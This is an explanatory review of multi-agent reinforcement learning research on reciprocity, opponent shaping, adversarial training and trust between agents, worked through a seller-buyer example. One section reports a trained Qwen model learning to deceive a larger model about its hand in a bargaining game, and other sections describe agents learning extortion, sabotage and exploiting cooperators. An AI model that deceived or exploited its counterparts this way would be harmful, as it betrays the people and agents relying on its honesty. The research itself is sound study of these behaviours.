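debit = (partner's expected reward after the move it made) − (partner's expected reward after the cooperative move)

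on the assumption that both sides cooperate from then on. When the running total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for k turns and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k by simulating the game, so that the partner loses more during the punishment than it gained by cheating.

The same arithmetic applies to a seller who ships before being paid. A buyer who doesn't pay the price of 8 keeps that 8 but loses a gain of 2 on each later sale the seller refuses, so cheating leaves the buyer worse off only if the seller refuses at least five sales.

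Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, a game on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. The table includes a "grim" agent that becomes permanently selfish after any move that its own cooperative policy would not have made.

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Points lost by not being selfish with a selfish partner | What a partner gains by cooperating rather than cheating |
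|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | 16 | 33 |

The grim agent was over-suspicious. It took every unfamiliar move for a betrayal, and so did no better than the selfish agent. The tit-for-tat agent tolerates unfamiliar habits, since a partner who takes a different route to the same coin gains nothing by it and adds nothing to the debit. A new, selfish agent learned to cooperate when the researchers trained it with the tit-for-tat agent as its fixed partner, but learned to steal coins when its partner always cooperated.

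The method needs a good simulation of the game and a full view of the partner's moves. It also assumes that any two ways of cooperating are compatible, which is not true in Hanabi. Because the agent always returns to cooperation, a partner that keeps cheating can take a little from it after every punishment.

### Judging by results alone

The same two researchers dropped the need to see the partner's moves in Peysakhovich and Lerer's *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017). This agent looks only at its own average reward. It cooperates while the average is above a threshold and plays selfishly while it is below:

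threshold = (1 − α) × (usual reward with a cooperator) + α × (usual reward with a cheat)

If those rewards are 3 and 0 and α is 0.2, the threshold is 2.4. A higher α makes the agent more lenient.

In their Fishery game, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish start on one side, where they are worth 1 point, and are worth 3 after swimming across. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other side. The agent cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with partners who caught everything. A partner can regain the agent's cooperation by leaving it extra fish, which the researchers call giving flowers to apologize.

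An agent that looks only at results has trouble telling cheating from bad luck. The researchers showed this with a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. They then changed the penalty to a one in ten chance of losing 20 points, which is the same loss on average. In games of 1,000 steps, many of the points a cheating partner scored now did no visible harm, and the agent reacted too late. Its partner did 5.7 points better by cheating than by cooperating, whereas under the original penalty it had done 3.3 points worse. The older tit-for-tat agent, which judges a move by its expected effect, still made cheating unprofitable.

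### Agents rewarded for returning favours

Both of these agents follow a switching rule that a programmer wrote. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, instead changed the reward, so that an agent learns to reciprocate while its partner is learning too. Their "Reciprocator" keeps a balance of how much the partner has helped or hurt it, minus how much it has helped or hurt the partner. At each step it gets an extra reward:

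extra reward = balance so far × effect of its present action on the partner

Suppose the partner has just lowered the Reciprocator's score by 2 points, so the balance is −2. An action that lowers the partner's score by 1 point then earns the Reciprocator an extra reward of (−2) × (−1) = 2, and the balance moves to −1. After a favour, the balance is positive, and the Reciprocator earns the extra reward for helping the partner.

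In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting almost all the time, but an ordinary learner paired with a Reciprocator ended up cooperating. The effect didn't always last, because the balance measures only departures from what the partner usually does. Once the partner cooperated reliably, its help no longer counted as a favour, the extra reward faded, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the partner. The partner then defected more, which restored the extra reward and restarted the cycle.

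The Reciprocator also needs to see its partner's rewards, which few real counterparts would reveal. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later entered it in tournaments with other learning methods. The Reciprocator came first in Chicken, but last in two other games and near the bottom in the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the rewards unchanged and has the agent model its opponent's cooperative and adversarial strategies.

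### Advantage Alignment

The Reciprocator uses *opponent shaping*, a family of methods in which an agent learns to influence what its partner learns. In the earliest of these methods, LOLA (2018), an agent calculates how a change in its own policy would alter its partner's next learning step. Agents trained with LOLA learned to play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the network's size, which rules it out for large language models.

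Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way. They assume that the partner wants to maximize its own reward and picks an action more often the more it expects to earn from it. An agent can then influence the partner by changing what the partner's actions pay. This leads to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens an action in proportion to its *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent's average in that situation. With A₁ for the agent's advantage and A₂ for the partner's, the new method strengthens the agent's action at turn t in proportion to

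A₁(t) + β γ A₂(t) × [ sum over earlier turns k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ]

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. A₂(t) measures whether the present turn is good or bad for the partner. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, and γ, a number just below 1, makes recent turns count for more. β sets the weight of everything added to the first term, so only the first term remains when β is zero.

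For example, suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent defects, which gives it an advantage of +1 and its partner −2. If the partner cheated on the previous turn, leaving the agent with an advantage of −2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) × (0.9 × −2) = +1.62. The total is +2.62, so training reinforces the defection. If the previous turn instead gave the agent an advantage of +2, the added term is −1.62 and the total is −0.62, so training discourages the defection. Ordinary reinforcement learning would encourage it in both cases.

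In small networks, this produced something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also trained agents for a game in which seven players harvest apples, which stop growing back if the players pick too many. Their best agent, tested in groups with two greedy players, scored 1.63 on a scale where a specially trained exploiter scored 1. The best of the other methods scored 0.94. Some caution is warranted, because Lee and colleagues left the method out of their tournament after they tried and failed to reproduce its published results.

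### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues brought Advantage Alignment to language models, using three games of ten rounds each.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The researchers called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that models could not recall what they had read about it.

In *Split No-Comm*, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. Both request quantities at the same time, and if the requests exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to Alice and 1 each to Bob. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to Alice and 5 to Bob, for a total of 55. If Bob leaves them all to Alice, the total is 100, but he has to count on her doing the same for him with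 items he values more than she does.

*Trust-and-Split* adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then claims a number of coins, after which both hands and both claims are revealed. Players who are honest and leave the coins to whoever values them more each average 50 a round. If both always claim everything, they each average 27.5.

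Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed every coin.

A model learned to lie when it trained against a partner that would believe it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B at low thinking effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to gain while the larger model lost. For instance, when it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would write that scissors beat rock and that its partner should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In the example the researchers examined, it reasoned about arithmetic but not about whether the claim was true. GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, fell for the same trick in a single run. These results are weak evidence of how either model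 would do with more thinking time.

### What the trained agents earned

Training for the combined reward doesn't solve the problem. It produced agents that earned almost the full 50 with each other in Trust-and-Split but only 17.5 with a greedy agent. Advantage Alignment did much better. The table gives average points per round over eight training runs of the Qwen model.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
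|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent with a greedy agent | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator with a greedy agent | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with an unconditional cooperator | 134.0 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |

A greedy partner gains little from these agents and lowers their payoffs only slightly. Against a partner that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, they lose the first round and then defect, as tit-for-tat does. They also forgive, as in one Trust-and-Split game where an agent claimed the coins after its partner had been greedy and went back to sharing once the partner did.

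In a harder test, the researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents specifically to beat them, using the same ordinary reinforcement learning that had been used to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. The new agents learned to cooperate and found no strategy that earned a higher reward. As in Go, such a test can miss weaknesses that a stronger attacker would find, but it is much better evidence of robustness than a match against a fixed greedy program.

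In the last row of the table, the trained agents seem to take advantage of partners who never retaliate. In Trust-and-Split, this may be because two of the eight training runs failed and produced greedy agents. If those two behaved exactly like the greedy agents in the table, the other six averaged about 43 points with an unconditional cooperator, who also got about 43. The same six would have averaged about 46 with copies of themselves, close to the maximum of 50. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents are still well ahead after a similar correction, so some of them probably did exploit cooperators there.

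When the researchers set β to zero, the agents became greedy in every run. Agents played half their practice games against earlier versions of themselves, and without these games they became greedy in Split No-Comm. The researchers also replayed each game several times with the same random draws, so that luck would not distort an agent's comparison of its results. Without these replays, the agents learned nothing useful in Trust-and-Split. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

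Setting β too high caused a failure in which agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves. The term multiplies the two players' advantages, so two negative advantages give a positive product. When the researchers tried the method on a different model, Olmo3, with the same settings, all three runs broke down and produced garbled text. The finished agent needs no special information, but training it requires the partner's rewards. A company has these when it trains with copies of its own agent, but it wouldn't have them for another company's agent.

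### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got cooperation without any such formula. They trained small networks with ordinary reinforcement learning in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scores 2 and the cooperator −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program with randomly chosen habits, such as cooperating 70% of the time after both had cooperated. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

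These agents learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers explain the result in three steps, and they tested each one separately.

An agent that meets many simple programs learns to work out its partner's habits during the game and adjust to them. This makes it vulnerable to extortion. Suppose a partner always answers defection with defection but answers cooperation with cooperation only two times in three. The adjusting agent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it 1/3 of a point per round instead of 0, while the extorter earns 4/3. When the researchers froze an adjusting agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it.

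They then trained two extorters against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating a little more and adjusted to the other's pressure, so both moved towards full cooperation. With one of the two training methods, some pairs later fell back into defection.

Two comparisons support this account. Agents that never met the simple programs ended up defecting, and so did agents that knew from the start of each game who their partner was. Neither group needed to work out a partner's habits during play, so they never became open to influence. This is awkward for designers because the flexibility that made cooperation possible also exposed the agents to exploitation.

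The cooperation therefore also depends on the partner's ability to retaliate. During training, the agents mostly defected once they identified a simple program that didn't reciprocate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in their own method, which learns a rule for updating an agent's policy. Their agent cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds when paired with a copy of itself, but in only 16.4% when paired with an ordinary learner, which cooperated in 92.9%. An agent's record of cooperating with its equals would not protect a customer who can't retaliate.

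### One meeting, or an offence nobody sees

All these agents rely on a later round in which to reward or punish, so reciprocity can't help a seller who meets each buyer only once. If tit-for-tat players know that the tenth round is the last, either can defect in that round and finish with 32 points instead of 30. If both foresee this, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first round. Reciprocity therefore depends on the players not knowing when the game will end, which Axelrod (2000) calls the shadow of the future.

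Gossip can partly replace repeated meetings. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents learned to judge each other from their own dealings and from gossip, and they cooperated more than agents trained with LOLA or another shaping method. Removing either source of information reduced cooperation. But all the agents were trained in the same way, so the result doesn't show what would happen if some of them spread false gossip for their own benefit.

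Reciprocity also requires that the victim can detect the offence. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, so a player learns of a lie before the next round. Most bargaining has no such reveal. The rice vendor who falsely claims that it can't go below $2.10 never has to show its costs, so the buyer may overpay every week for a year without learning that there was anything to retaliate against.

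## Training against hostile partners without teaching general distrust

An agent that can't retaliate has to be ready for a bad partner before it meets one. The obvious way is to train it with a partner that scores higher when the agent scores lower. Self-play in Go does this automatically, and the researchers who attacked KataGo did it deliberately. In a cooperative game the method tends to fail, because the easiest way to lower a teammate's score is to ruin the game for both.

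### Partners that wreck the game

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to explain the problem. The agent chooses A or B at the same time as its partner chooses C, D or E, and both get the same number of points.

| Agent's choice | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
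| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner rewarded only for lowering the agent's score plays E every time, even though it loses a point too. The agent gets −1 whether it plays A or B, so it has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage*, meaning that the training objective leads an agent to act against its own interest in the underlying game.

The agent may also learn to be too suspicious. Suppose it could sit out and get 0.1 points whatever its partner did. Training against a partner that always plays E would reward it for sitting out, and it would then sit out every time, even with partners who would have earned it a full point.

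### Adversaries that would suit somebody

Lauffer and colleagues restrict which policies the adversary may use. As before, U(π, σ) is what the agent's policy π earns on average with partner σ. The adversary is then

the σ with the lowest U(π, σ), among policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner

This rules out E, because C and D both earn more than E whatever the agent does. C is allowed because it is the best reply to A, and D because it is the best reply to B.

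If the agent always plays A, the adversary now plays D, and both get 0. This time the agent can improve by playing B more often. If it plays A with probability p, it earns p against C and 1 − p against D. The adversary chooses the move that earns the agent less, so the agent does best with p = ½, earning 0.5 with every partner the rule allows.

An agent that mixes to get that guarantee earns only 0.5 with a partner who always plays C, while an agent that always plays A earns 1.

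The restriction changes nothing in a zero-sum game. The adversary that hurts the agent most also gets the highest reward, so it is already a best response to the agent itself.

### How Rational Policy Gradient trains them

*Rational Policy Gradient* splits the adversary's job between two learners because it would be impractical to check every candidate adversary against every possible partner. The *base agent* is the adversary that the victim will meet, and it learns only to raise its own score. It trains in a separate copy of the game with a *manipulator* as its partner. The manipulator has the hostile objective but never interacts with the victim, so it can do harm only by influencing what the base agent learns. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

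Each update has two main steps:

1. The program works out how the base agent's policy would change if it took a learning step, or several, towards a better score with the manipulator.
2. It adjusts the manipulator so that the base agent, after that change, would leave the victim with a lower score.

The base agent then takes a real learning step with the adjusted manipulator. This is a form of opponent shaping, like Advantage Alignment.

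In the small game, suppose the victim always plays A. The base agent plays D with probability q and otherwise C. The manipulator takes the victim's seat and plays B with probability m. The base agent then earns

(1 − m)(1 − q) + mq

which grows at the rate 2m − 1 as q increases. A learning step of size a therefore changes q to

q′ = q + a(2m − 1)

The victim would earn 1 − q′ against the changed base agent. To lower this, the manipulator raises m, so it plays B more often. The base agent learns to play D because D suits a partner who plays B, and D leaves the victim with nothing. The manipulator can't teach the base agent to play E this way, because E earns −1 with every partner.

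When the victim learns too, the two sides can keep responding to each other, with the victim switching between A and B and the adversary between D and C. Lauffer and colleagues found that the victim settled on an even mixture of A and B when the manipulator looked enough learning steps ahead.

They also give base agents a little practice with the partners used in the evaluation, weighted at 0.1 to 0.15 in the larger games. Without this practice, a manipulator could lower scores simply by leaving the base agent unprepared for those partners, but too much of it removes the manipulator's influence.

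### Diversity without sabotage

One use of the method is to repair *adversarial diversity*, a way of producing agents with different conventions. It trains a population to score well in self-play and badly in cross-play. For two agents, the objective adds up, for each of them,

(score with itself) − λ × (score with the other agent)

where Lauffer and colleagues set λ to 0.25. A low cross-play score is supposed to show that the agents have found different ways to play, but they can also get one by sabotaging each other.

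In the smallest Overcooked kitchen, the agents cooked normally with their own partners but blocked the plates when paired with the other agent.

| Method | Score with own partner | Score with the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

The last row suggests that this kitchen allows almost no incompatible habits, so the low scores above it came from sabotage. CoMeDi tries to make self-play and cross-play look alike so that agents can't tell when to sabotage, but an agent may be able to sabotage without knowing which one it is in. In one of Lauffer and colleagues' examples, a pair can switch to an action that lowers its self-play score by 0.1 and one of the cross-play scores by 1. With λ at 0.25, the pair loses 0.1 from self-play but gains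 0.25 from the lower cross-play score, so it benefits from switching even though the game has only one move and nothing to observe.

The repaired method also trains agents that cope better with partners they haven't trained with. Lauffer and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial diversity and two versions of self-play, one of which encouraged more random exploration. They trained agents with each method five times and paired all the resulting agents. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass onions to the other, the two kinds of self-play agent couldn't work together at all. The repaired method's agents scored almost perfectly with every partner when they received the onions. The researchers report on their project page that the repaired method's agents had the highest average cross-play scores in all the Overcooked kitchens when paired with separately trained agents of the same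 kind.

In cut-down three- and four-colour versions of Hanabi, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better. Self-play with more exploration also did well, unlike in most Hanabi research. Lauffer and colleagues suggest this is because their agents had no memory or because the games were simpler.

### Searching for a convention to break

The same method can attack an agent that is already trained. In the smallest kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 with its usual partner, and Rational Policy Gradient found a partner that cut the score to 4.6. An unrestricted attacker stood in front of the plates, but this adversary moved anticlockwise. The agent had learned to move around its partner clockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. An anticlockwise cook would do well with a partner that also moved anticlockwise, so Rational Policy Gradient had found a convention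 that the agent depended on.

The search is unreliable, though. In an earlier draft, Lauffer and colleagues reported that it found a weakness in only two of five runs.

A broader comparison used a version of STORM in which the two players can't see each other's position. The players collect red and green coins. When they meet, the game draws one coin from each, and both get a point if the colours match. Each agent faced two attacks. One minimizes the agent's score, and the other maximizes its *regret*, which is how much more a policy suited to the adversary would have earned. The table gives the agents' average scores under both attacks.

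| How the agent was trained | Attack on score | Attack on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an adversary that lowers its score, unrestricted | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with Rational Policy Gradient | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against an adversary that raises its regret, unrestricted | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The same, with Rational Policy Gradient | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 0.96 | 0.25 |

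An agent trained against an unrestricted adversary that lowered its score could not earn anything, even with partners that would have cooperated with a suitable policy. The self-play agent looked safe under the first attack but did badly under the second. Adversarial diversity worked best with unfamiliar partners in the kitchens, but here it protected the agent little better than self-play did.

The repaired version of adversarial diversity took about six times as long to train as self-play. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the base agents learn policies that are best responses to any partner.

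### Does the rule admit the right adversaries?

The kitchen, coin and card games all give both players the same reward. When the players' interests differ, the rule allows the rule-only counterpart as a training partner. A buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay is a best response to a seller who always ships first, so a seller trained this way can meet such a buyer, which never happens under the cooperative training methods discussed earlier.

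But such an adversary can also teach an agent to yield. Lauffer and colleagues tested this in the game of chicken, where each player either yields or stands firm. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both stand firm, each gets −10. The adversary always stood firm, so the agent learned always to yield. The rule made no difference, because standing firm is the best response to a player who yields.

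In the sale example, the outcome depends on whether the adversary tries to minimize the seller's score or maximize the seller's regret. Suppose a seller deals with the same buyer ten times, at the earlier payoffs of 3 for a paid sale, −5 for an unpaid one and 1 for cash on delivery.

| Seller's policy | With an honest buyer | With a buyer who never pays unless forced | Lowest score | Highest regret |
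|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ship first | 30 | −50 | −50 | 60 |
| Ship first until cheated, then cash on delivery | 30 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Always cash on delivery | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A seller could earn at most 30 with the honest buyer and 10 with the other. An adversary that lowers the seller's score therefore teaches it to demand cash from everyone, which guarantees 10. An adversary that raises regret teaches it to prefer conditional cooperation, because turning away honest business leaves the seller 20 below its best possible score, while being cheated once leaves it 6 below.

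This makes regret the more promising objective for avoiding general distrust, but Lauffer and colleagues did not test it on anything like a repeated sale. Their games in which players' interests differed were all small payoff tables.

The rule excludes from training any saboteur that gives up its own reward to do harm, such as a hacked teammate. In the first game, the agent loses nothing by this, since no reply to E helps. In other games, an agent that recognizes a saboteur can work around it, but it may never learn how if it never trains with one.

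The rule also has a gap, because a best response only has to do well in situations that arise with the partner it suits. If a seller always demands cash on delivery, the buyer never receives goods before paying. A buyer who would pay later, one who would never pay and one who would smash the goods are all best responses to that seller. Likewise, a cook could work perfectly with a partner who walks clockwise, yet block the plates whenever anybody walked the other way. Practice with the evaluation partners should discourage such behaviour, but the rule doesn't forbid it.

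*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) also uses an adversary trained to raise the agent's regret, but limits it to choosing among partners produced by a fixed model of cooperative play. This exposes the agent to awkward partners while preventing deliberate sabotage. It presumably also leaves out counterparts who cheat for profit, so the method suits a household robot better than an AI seller.

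### Mixing hostile partners into the team

A simpler approach is to keep the saboteurs in training but limit how often the agent meets them. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) train a hostile double for every member of a team. Before each game, the program replaces a fixed share of the team, chosen at random, with their doubles. The doubles try to lower the team's score, and the remaining members aren't told who has been replaced.

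In a team of ten where half are hostile, each remaining member could face any of 126 sets of five hostile teammates. Training separate attackers for every set would be impractical, but this method needs only 20 policies, one for each member and one for its hostile double. Researchers can then use the trained doubles to test other teams.

The fixed share of hostile partners determines how much caution the agents learn. In the one-off sale, a seller demands cash from everyone if more than a quarter of the buyers it meets in training are hostile, and ships first to everyone if fewer are. A later method by Phan, Belzner and colleagues varies the number of hostile members during training.

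Training an agent with a mixture of partners, some of them hostile, does not have to teach it general distrust if it can tell them apart during play. Weis and colleagues included simple programs that mostly defected among the training partners, and their agents still came to cooperate with one another.

Training against hostile partners also protects a team better when those partners learn. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trains teams to share resources while some members try to take more than their share. The researchers then trained a new free-rider against each finished team and measured its advantage with a ratio that approaches 1 as the advantage disappears. The ratio was 1.8 to 2.2 for teams trained against fixed free-riders and about 1.2 to 1.5 for those trained against learning ones. Training against a single learning free-rider worked about as well as training against a population of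 four.

### Teams with one bad member

In computing, a component with a *Byzantine* failure keeps running but may do anything, including the most harmful thing possible. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train teams for the possibility that one member has failed in this way. The other members don't know which one has failed, or whether any has.

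Let θ stand for who, if anyone, is hostile, and V(π, θ) for what the team earns with policy π when that member does its worst. A policy that relies on fixed odds maximizes

sum over θ of P(θ) × V(π, θ)

Li, Guo and colleagues replace the fixed odds P(θ) with P(θ | history), the probability of θ given what an agent has seen so far in the game. A small network learns to estimate this probability during training, when the identities of the hostile agents are available. Agents can then cooperate fully while their teammates behave normally, and can become cautious about one teammate without distrusting the rest.

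The researchers tested this in a small matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. They froze each trained team, took over one member at a time and trained it to do the most damage it could. Under attack, the teams that updated their beliefs scored close to the maximum possible in all three games, and about as well as teams that were told who was hostile. Without an attacker, they did about as well as teams with ordinary cooperative training.

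In an otherwise similar version without the belief network, soldiers don't update their beliefs, and they sometimes spread their fire over two enemies instead of concentrating it on one. In one battle, the hostile soldier moved forward, and two injured teammates retreated as though it were coming to help them. That left another injured soldier exposed, and the enemy killed it.

These results are encouraging because caution didn't reduce cooperation among good partners. But each member was either fully cooperative or fully hostile for a whole game, unlike a buyer who pays nine times and keeps the money on the tenth. The method's theoretical advantage also depends on beliefs eventually converging on the truth, which may take longer than a short game allows.

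Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study what a team can learn without being given any odds in advance. A central planner chooses everyone's action, but hidden members may secretly do something else. The planner sees only its own plan and the results. Sun and Wang prove that

shortfall in security = shortfall in actual results + damage the attackers could have done but didn't

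where both shortfalls are measured against the best guarantee that any plan could offer. Their learning method makes the first term on the right small, on average, over many games. No method can do the same for the second from results alone.

Suppose a delivery team can use either of two routes, and a hidden member could wreck deliveries on one of them but has not yet interfered with either. The records look the same whichever route is vulnerable, so collecting more of them won't help the planner choose the safe one.

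Choosing a route at random may help if the saboteur has to act before learning the plan, much as mixing A and B protected the agent in the first game. Sun and Wang show that randomizing cannot improve the team's best guarantee if the saboteur sees the plan first.

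## Deciding how far to trust a particular counterpart

In the experiments with hidden saboteurs, agents could stay cooperative until the evidence pointed to a particular teammate. A seller can treat buyers similarly, starting with an estimate of how likely a buyer is to be conventional (to pay voluntarily) and revising it after each bill.

For a single sale, shipping first is the better choice only if payment is more than 75% likely, which matches the earlier break-even share of one bad buyer in four. Suppose the seller starts out 90% sure that a new buyer is conventional, and tries the buyer out with small bills before shipping a large order. A conventional buyer misses 5% of small bills by oversight, and a rule-only buyer skips half of them. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, and 90% is the same as odds of 9 to 1:

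new odds = old odds × P(what happened | conventional buyer) / P(what happened | rule-only buyer)

| Event | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Belief that the buyer is conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 9 | 90% |
| Small bill unpaid | 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Next small bill paid | 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Another small bill paid | 1.9 | 3.25 | 76% |

One missed bill rules out shipping the large order, and two payments are just enough to make up for it. The order doesn't affect the final figure, so a buyer who pays twice and then misses a bill also ends at 76%, but never drops below the threshold on the way.

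The example assumes that a conventional buyer always pays the large bill and a rule-only buyer never does. If conventional buyers missed 5% of large bills, the seller would need to be 79% sure that the buyer is conventional. It should then wait for a third payment, which would make it 86% sure.

### A buyer who waits for the large bill

A patient exploiter pays every small bill, then defaults on the large one. After ten small payments, the calculation gives a 99.98% chance that such a buyer keeps to convention.

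The error is assuming that every rule-only buyer skips half its small bills. A patient exploiter pays all of them, while a conventional buyer pays only 95%, so each payment is slight evidence that the buyer is a patient exploiter. Suppose the seller allows for this and starts by assuming 90% of buyers are conventional, 8% are careless cheats and 2% are patient exploiters. The probability that the buyer is conventional peaks at about 97% after six payments, then slowly falls. The probability that the buyer is a patient exploiter rises from 2% to 3.6% after ten payments. More small bills can't settle which of these two the buyer is, because both kinds pay them.

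The seller can limit how much it ships on credit instead. As before, the buyer gains 2 on each ordinary sale. A selfish buyer who expects n more sales, and knows that the seller will refuse them all after a default, loses 2n by defaulting. It therefore pays any bill up to

credit limit = 2n

With ten sales still to come, the limit is 20, or two and a half ordinary orders at 8 each, and it falls to zero as the last sale approaches. This kind of limit would also have worked against the Diplomacy deviator that waited to cheat until retaliation no longer mattered. But the seller has to know roughly how much future business the buyer expects, which is none if the buyer plans to disappear.

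### A seller who never finds out

After the first missed bill, a cautious seller might demand cash on delivery for everything, including small orders. This precaution keeps the seller from learning which type of buyer it has, because conventional and rule-only buyers both pay at the door. Each payment multiplies the odds by 1, so the seller's belief stays at 47% however long the buyer goes on paying.

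In this example, a seller who reacts like this whenever its belief falls below 75% stops trusting every buyer who misses either of the first two bills. That includes nearly 10% of conventional buyers, and it costs the seller 2 on each later sale to them.

The 75% threshold is also too strict if more sales are coming. Suppose the seller expects N sales and can switch to cash after the first default. Shipping first then gains 2N with a conventional buyer and loses 6 with a rule-only buyer who defaults at once. It is worth trying if the seller's belief is above

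6 / (2N + 6) = 3 / (N + 3)

A seller needs at least 75% trust in a buyer to justify shipping if it expects one sale, but only 23% if it expects ten. A seller expecting ten sales should ship to a buyer it trusts at 47%, partly because it will learn more about the buyer by doing so. The credit limit still applies if the buyer may be a patient exploiter.

### Risking only what the other side has given away

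Game theorists have studied a stricter way of limiting losses. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) considers repeated two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result, called the *value* of the game. Switching to a strategy that exploits an opponent's habits may earn more, but the opponent may have faked those habits. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that exploitation always risks the guaranteed value. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), the 2015 paper disproved this.

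The solution is to keep a tally of *gifts*. An opponent makes a gift by playing a move that does worse than it needed to against the player's equilibrium strategy. After each round,

new tally = old tally + (player's expected payoff against the opponent's move) − (value of the game)

and the player may use an exploiting strategy only if its worst expected loss is no bigger than the tally.

Rock-paper-scissors can be given a fourth move, "surrender", which loses 1 point to each of the other three. The equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the game's value is 0. If the opponent surrenders once, the tally rises to 1. The player can now play paper to exploit the opponent's preference for rock, risking a loss of at most 1. If the opponent plays rock, the tally rises to 2. If it plays scissors, the tally drops to 0 and the player returns to the equilibrium.

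The tally uses expected payoffs rather than points scored, so lucky wins don't count. This makes the method very cautious. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, even an opponent who always plays rock makes no gifts, because the equilibrium strategy averages 0 against every move. A player who insists on complete safety therefore can't exploit that opponent.

Hidden cards complicate the calculation in poker, so the player assumes the worst about whatever it did not see. Full-sized poker is also too large for computers to find an exact equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst result the player could get with its original strategy, and test this version on simplified forms of poker.

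Under strict safety, the seller would never ship first. Cash on delivery earns 1 from every buyer, so no buyer can make a gift and the tally stays at 0. The seller therefore needs an allowance to start with. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) lets every strategy the agent tries, including those meant only to gather information, fall short of the guaranteed result by up to a fixed amount ρ. If the seller ships first on a random share q of orders, its worst expected result is 1 − 6q per sale. With ρ at 0.6, it can ship first on one order in ten and so keep learning about a buyer it distrusts.

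The seller could also start its tally at 6, enough to risk one ordinary order. Each paid order adds 2, the difference between 3 and 1. After nine paid orders the tally is 24, and the seller can ship an order four times the usual size. If a patient exploiter then defaults, the seller loses at most the 18 it gained by trusting the exploiter, plus the original 6.

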